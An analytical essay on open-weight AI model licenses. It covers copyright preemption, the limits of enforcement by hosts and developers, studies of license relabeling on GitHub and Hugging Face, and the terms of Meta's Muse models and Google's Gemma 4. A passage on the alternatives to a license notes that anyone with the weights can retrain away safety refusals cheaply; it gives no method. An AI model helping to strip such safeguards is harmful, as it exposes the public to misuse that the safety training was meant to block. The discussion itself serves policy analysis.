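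### Can copyright law override the contract?

Even a valid contract might not be enforceable. US copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. This can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to give itself rights that Congress chose not to grant.

Courts disagree about when this rule defeats a contract:

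| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | An agreement between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so the seller of a database could enforce its terms. Many courts follow this decision. |
| *Genius v. Google* (2022) | A lyrics website could not sue Google for breaking its terms by copying its transcriptions, because the claim was really about copying. |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts, because this would create "its own private copyright system". |

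The last decision came from a federal district court in California, whose law Meta chose to govern the Llama license. The decision doesn't bind other judges, but it is an unwelcome precedent for Meta.

The risk is greatest for Meta's old ban on training other language models with Llama's outputs, because it restricts the reuse of text that Meta probably doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley also consider rules about naming derivatives close to copyright. They think narrow bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive, since a rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than the right to copy. By that reasoning, the ban on using a model to operate a power grid might survive because it concerns public safety.

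Other US laws add little. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the main federal law against hacking has not covered people who misuse a system they are allowed to enter. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that getting around a model's safety training doesn't break the law against circumventing copy protection. Meta's newer policies forbid removing safety measures from Llama, but Meta would probably have to enforce that ban as a contract.

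The California AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to include a license term that makes licensees preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that knows a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. But the duty to revoke arises only once the developer knows of the violation, so it gives developers no reason to look for violations.

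### What can hosts and cloud providers enforce?

If the electric company used Llama through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), the provider could cut off its access. Cloud providers have contracts with their customers and receive their requests, so they can filter those requests and suspend accounts without going to court or owning any copyright in the weights.

It is less clear that cloud providers enforce the developers' rules. The providers have their own use policies, which don't match the developers'. Klyman found that AWS offered models from seven developers, including Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60 percent of the 127 prohibited uses. To enforce them all, AWS would have to apply each policy separately or apply the strictest version of every rule to all the models. Klyman saw little evidence that providers were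 using the available request-filtering tools to enforce developers' policies.

Sites that distribute model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, have less power to enforce the terms. They can make people accept a license before downloading a model, and they can remove the model, but they don't see how people use it once they have downloaded it. Klyman cites research showing that both sites have struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models.

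Companies often choose open weights because they don't want anyone else to see their data. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, calls the ability to run a model entirely in-house a "meaningful benefit" for companies with sensitive information. When a company does this, neither Meta nor cloud providers can see how it uses the model.

### What have developers done so far?

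Meta came closest to legal enforcement in March 2023, after the first LLaMA leaked, when it sent takedown notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act to have unofficial copies removed. A website that receives such a notice normally removes the material to avoid liability. If the person who posted it objects, the website restores it unless the complainant sues within about two weeks. An objection would therefore have forced Meta either to let the copy return or to argue in court that it had a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. The notices concerned unauthorized copies, not how anyone used the model.

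In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama 2 to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and contrary to its policy. Discovering the use took no special technology, because the researchers had described the tool in a published paper. Meta doesn't appear to have taken legal action, and an American court order seems unlikely to have stopped a Chinese military institute.

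A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. This is an exception to its use policy, which still forbids military work. Meta has no obvious way to stop armed forces that lack its permission from using Llama.

Image generators offered what Henderson and Lemley call "perfect test cases". Almost all licenses for models such as Stable Diffusion prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people have used the models to make such images. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had sued these users. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that offered to make the images, but he sued on behalf of the public and didn't need a model license to do so.

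Klyman reports that Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its general policy for generative AI. That policy covers hosted models such as Gemini, where enforcement should be easier than for Gemma.

Large AI companies can afford to sue, but they have reasons not to. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. If they persuaded a court to enforce their own terms strictly, the website owners could use the decision against them. Losing would also hurt Meta, because it relies on similar terms to keep other companies from collecting data from Facebook and Instagram. It lost one such case, against Bright Data, in January 2024.

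### Do people comply anyway?

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether license restrictions survive when programmers build software on a model. They searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, analyzed the code to confirm that each program ran the model, and compared its license with the model's. In 35.5 percent of cases, a permissive license had replaced a more restrictive one. Where the model had an AI-specific license with use restrictions, only 0.4 percent of programs had a license of the same kind.

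*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to a program. This time, when a model had an AI-specific license such as Llama's, the program kept it in 4.2 percent of cases. The sample was different, so this doesn't mean that compliance improved. One of the models, StarCoder, writes computer code and has a RAIL license. Of 321 programs that used it and had a recognizable license, 314 had dropped the restrictions from their label.

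The 2025 paper calls this "systemic non-compliance", which seems too strong. A program that uses Llama often downloads the weights from Hugging Face instead of including them. Meta's license still applies to those weights, and the programmer is free to put their own code under the MIT license. Both studies also compare license labels, which don't show whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Their results are more relevant to who has accepted the contract, because someone who checks only the program's license will usually see no sign that the model has restrictions.

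Relabeling is harder to excuse when people publish a modified model, because the new model contains the old weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared models on Hugging Face with the models they were made from. When the license changed, it usually became less restrictive, and Llama, Gemma and RAIL licenses were among the ones people most often abandoned. Anyone who publishes a modified Gemma without the restrictions breaks the pass-through clause.

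People also ignore terms that would be easy to follow. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, wrote in October 2026 that "almost no one complies" with requirements to display a "Built with" label (Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*), though he gives no count. Meta could easily check for the label on any public product known to use Llama, so difficulty of detection can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits. Meta included a similar requirement in the license for Muse Spark Open, a much larger model released that month. Lambert calls that license "unproven in court" and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

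Big companies are probably more careful. Cooley tells its clients to treat the license as the first legal issue when they choose an open-weight model, and to check the licensing history of any weights they get through an intermediary. Klyman also expects businesses to comply with use policies to avoid legal risk. Even an unenforceable term can lead a company to choose another model rather than test the term in court.

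The same caution can discourage useful work. Klyman notes that Llama 2's ban on operating heavy machinery could plausibly cover a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Henderson and Lemley point out that Meta's ban on circumventing Llama's safety measures has no exception for researchers testing how well those measures work.

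## How much control does a license give over a released model?

A license is one of the controls a developer can use, and the others don't need a court to enforce them. The developer can keep the weights private and run the model as a service, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing the weights. Meta used all of these controls on its Muse models in 2026, so those models are a good test of what a license adds.

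### The alternatives to a license

If only Meta has a model's weights, nobody else can alter the model without stealing them. Meta can also see requests, close accounts, and correct a fault for every user at once.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently. It can release a safer version later, but it can't replace or delete the copies people already have.

A model keeps its safety training after release because the learned refusals are part of the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it in October. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which Meta engineers wrote, the extra training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Guardrails are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights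 doesn't get Meta's guardrails, and the model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends that users add their own.

Lambert estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score by only one point on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The weakness of safety training is that anyone with the weights can train the model again. Researchers have removed the refusals from earlier open-weight models with few examples and little money. PyTorch announced tools for further training of Muse Spark Open in the same post that described its safety training. Most developers will use such tools for ordinary purposes, such as training the model on their company's code, but the same methods can train it to stop refusing.

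Meta also checked the model against its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers what the company considers the most severe risks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reported that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and promised a full evaluation report later. It did not mention whether Meta had tested the model after deliberately training the refusals away, which is the most important test for published weights.

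Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, a stronger model it had unveiled a few days earlier. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. But if security was part of the decision, Meta did not think safety training and a license would be enough for this model.

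### Whom can a license steer?

A license works best on people whom the developer can find and who have something to lose, such as large companies. Companies that host a model for paying customers are especially easy to find because they advertise it. Hosts matter more for large models than for small ones. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta's demonstration of running it at home used two high-end Mac Studio desktops with about a terabyte of memory in total, so most people will find it easier to pay a host. Meta named seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, that offered the model through their own services on the day of release. It could plausibly negotiate with all seven, and an agreement could require a host to filter requests or report abuse. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, runs on a personal computer, so there may be no host to negotiate with.

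This advantage is likely to shrink as desktop computers get more memory. It also depends on nobody hosting the model in secret or from a country where Meta can't effectively sue.

A license does almost nothing to restrain anonymous or hostile users. A fraudster can download the weights under a false name and run them on a rented machine. Foreign armed forces can use a model openly, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama 2. Users like these who ignore the policy lose only the legal right to use the model, which they don't need in order to run it.

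### Are use policies worth having anyway?

One defense of use policies is that they set norms. A bank's software team may never have thought about whether a language model should decide who gets a loan. A written ban forces someone in the company to consider the question, and gives an employee who objects something to point to. The policy also gives a host a reason to refuse a customer, and lets the developer publicly disown a use, even one it can't stop.

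The usual reply is that these policies burden only law-abiding users, who are the least likely to do harm. On this view, criminals ignore the restrictions, while a robotics company has to ask a lawyer whether its product counts as heavy machinery.

This reply is a strong answer to the idea that a license prevents malicious use, but it overlooks carelessness. A utility that lets an unreliable model control part of a power grid could do great damage without intending any. Utilities are easy to identify and generally try to follow their contracts, so a ban might well stop a careless one. But Meta is an odd choice to set rules for power grids. A regulator could require tests and approve the safe uses, whereas Meta's policy forbids them all and leaves the utility to apply for an exception.

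Hosts have their own use policies, so the point about them is also weaker than it looks. Apache 2.0 doesn't prevent a cloud company from closing the account of a customer who uses Gemma 4 for fraud. The developer's policy matters only when the host would otherwise have allowed the use and the developer is willing to enforce it.

Google seems to have decided that its own use policy wasn't worth keeping. When it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0 in April 2026, it said it was responding to feedback from developers and wanted to remove restrictive barriers and give them full control over their data, infrastructure and models. The change dropped the Prohibited Use Policy and Google's claimed right to restrict use remotely, even though Gemma 4 was more capable than the earlier Gemma models that had carried both terms. Google therefore probably didn't think the terms prevented much harm, though it may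 have thought they prevented some, but not enough to justify the burden on honest users.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, which had received a "middling reaction", but noted that Zuckerberg was promising new open-source models in the Muse family. Meta released the first of them four months later.

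| Month (2026) | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Kept them |
| August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Published them under Apache 2.0 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Launched the model without deciding |
| October | Muse Wonder | Kept them |
| October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Published them under the Muse Model License |

Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had offered as a service since August. Meta gave its small model the loosest license, put more conditions on a large one, and withheld its strongest model.

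The terms of the license are better evidence of Meta's motive than this pattern is. A company concerned with either safety or revenue would restrict a more capable model more, because such a model can do more harm and is worth more money.

### The Muse Model License

Meta describes the Muse Spark Open license as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Like the Llama licenses, it makes an acceptable-use policy binding. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that military and critical infrastructure uses are prohibited. Companies may use the model for internal research and applications.

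Products built on the model must display a label, which Riley gives as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert as "Built with Muse".

Lambert also reports that the terms cover derivatives and the model's outputs, and he thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use Muse Spark Open to write training data. Suppose a start-up trains a small customer-service model on 100,000 sample conversations written by Muse Spark Open. If the terms cover those conversations, the start-up's customers may have to display Meta's label and obey Meta's use policy, although the small model contains none of Meta's weights. Since Llama 3.1, Meta had required only that such a model's name begin with "Llama". The broader terms are also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defense of distillation two months earlier.

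The main commercial term is a revenue threshold of $20 million, and the two accounts of it conflict:

| | Riley | Lambert |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 months | One month |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service | Companies deploying the model, counting revenue from their entire business |

The difference in period is large, since $20 million a month is $240 million a year. A host with revenue of $100 million a year would need Meta's agreement according to Riley but not according to Lambert. The difference in scope affects many more companies. If Lambert is right, a supermarket chain that takes in a billion dollars a month and builds a shopping assistant on the model would need an agreement. If Riley is right, it would not, because it doesn't sell access to the model.

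Riley's account of the scope is more likely, because it includes the specific detail that developers pay no fee to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. Lambert himself explains such thresholds as a way to get a share of the revenue from companies that resell inference, or running a model for customers, which a supermarket doesn't do. The period is harder to settle. Riley's phrase "gross revenue over a 12-month period" sounds more like contract language, but that is weak evidence. The license's definition is binding, so a host with revenue between $20 million and $240 million a year has good reason to check it before relying on either account.

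Under either version, the threshold affects much smaller companies than the Llama user cap does, because a fairly small host can pass $20 million a year.

### Which clauses are about safety?

One way to sort the clauses is to ask which would still serve a purpose if the model were too weak to help anyone do harm. A ban on using it for weapons would serve none. Meta would still want its label on other companies' products and payment from hosts. It would also still have reason to keep the user cap and the Llama clause that ends the license of anyone who sues Meta over intellectual property.

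By this test, the use policy is the only part of the Muse Model License that clearly serves safety, and even there Meta's motives are mixed. The military ban also protects Meta's reputation, and Meta has exempted American defense agencies from the same ban in Llama's policy. The license's terms on outputs could serve either purpose. They extend the use restrictions to models that imitate Muse Spark Open, and they also discourage competitors from making cheap imitations.

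Meta is in a much better position to enforce the business clauses than the military ban. There are few hosts and they publish their prices, so Meta can easily see who is selling the model. It can also calculate what it loses when a host refuses to sign, which is the fee the host avoided. It could do neither for most breaches of the military ban, so the license gives Meta less control over the more dangerous conduct.

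A developer can also write its own license without seeking much control. NVIDIA (2026) released an Open Model Agreement in April that it intends for permissive use. The agreement allows commercial use of the models and distribution of derivatives, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of the outputs.

In an August 2026 survey of the top 500 models, 17.8 percent had custom licenses with a use policy and 61.4 percent had permissive licenses. Gemma's terms covered 17 models, or 3.4 percent. A single count can't show a trend, and it gives an obscure model the same weight as one that millions of people use. If the survey relied on license labels chosen by uploaders, it may also overstate the permissive share, because people who publish modified models often replace a restrictive label with a looser one.

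### Why did Google and Meta change their terms?

Competition from China is the most popular explanation. Lambert wrote in October that, without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. Many of the Chinese models have permissive licenses. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg emphasized competition with Chinese rivals when Meta released Muse Glimmer.

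Competition explains the licensing of Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 well, since a developer who can get a similar model under Apache 2.0 or MIT has little reason to accept stricter terms. It does not explain why Meta released Muse Spark Open under the Muse Model License. If competition had decided the license, Muse Spark Open would have needed a permissive one most, because Chinese models still led it in coding, one of the two things Meta built it for. Riley gives its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, as 76.4, against 85 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

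Perhaps Meta thought it could impose the conditions without losing many users. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, and that licenses have not so far determined which models people adopt. He still considers a complicated license an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back.

Some Chinese licenses are restrictive too. The consultancy IntuitionLabs notes that Alibaba's license for Qwen2.5-72B and Tencent's for its Hunyuan models both set a threshold at 100 million monthly users, a seventh of Meta's cap for Llama. Lambert adds that other prominent developers of open models have begun to set revenue thresholds. Meta is therefore partly following its competitors on commercial terms.

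Another explanation is that custom licenses require more legal work. Lawyers already know Apache 2.0, but someone has to read and interpret a custom license and check it for changes with each release. This extra work matters most for a small model. A programmer who wants one to sort incoming email will probably choose another model rather than ask the legal department, but a company that plans to build its business on an 816-billion-weight model can pay for legal advice. Google's stated reasons for changing Gemma's license fit this explanation closely.

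The EU AI Act adds to the incentive to choose an open-source license, but only for small models. As Constantin noted, the Act's open-source exemption does not cover frontier models such as Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta would probably have gained little under the Act by releasing it under Apache 2.0.

Revenue from hosting best explains the Muse Model License. Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, but according to Fortune, its rivals "captured more revenue by selling access". Meta now sells access to Muse models itself, so every host that offers Muse Spark Open is a competitor as well as a distributor. Meta can take a share of a host's sales through a separate agreement. Demand has also grown. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open weights partly to surging inference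 costs and to businesses that want control of their models.

On the day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists the same prices for the version that Meta sells. Hosts with different equipment and costs would not normally arrive at identical prices. They may have agreements with Meta, or they may have copied Meta's price on the first day, intending to compete later.

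Hosting revenue also explains why Meta treated Muse Glimmer differently, since people can run that model on their own computers, which leaves hosts with less revenue to share. Developers' complaints and the growing number of permissively licensed alternatives better explain Google's decision. The largest Gemma 4 model at launch had 31 billion weights, about the same as Muse Glimmer, but size doesn't explain the decision because the earlier Gemma models were small too and Google kept them under custom terms for two years.
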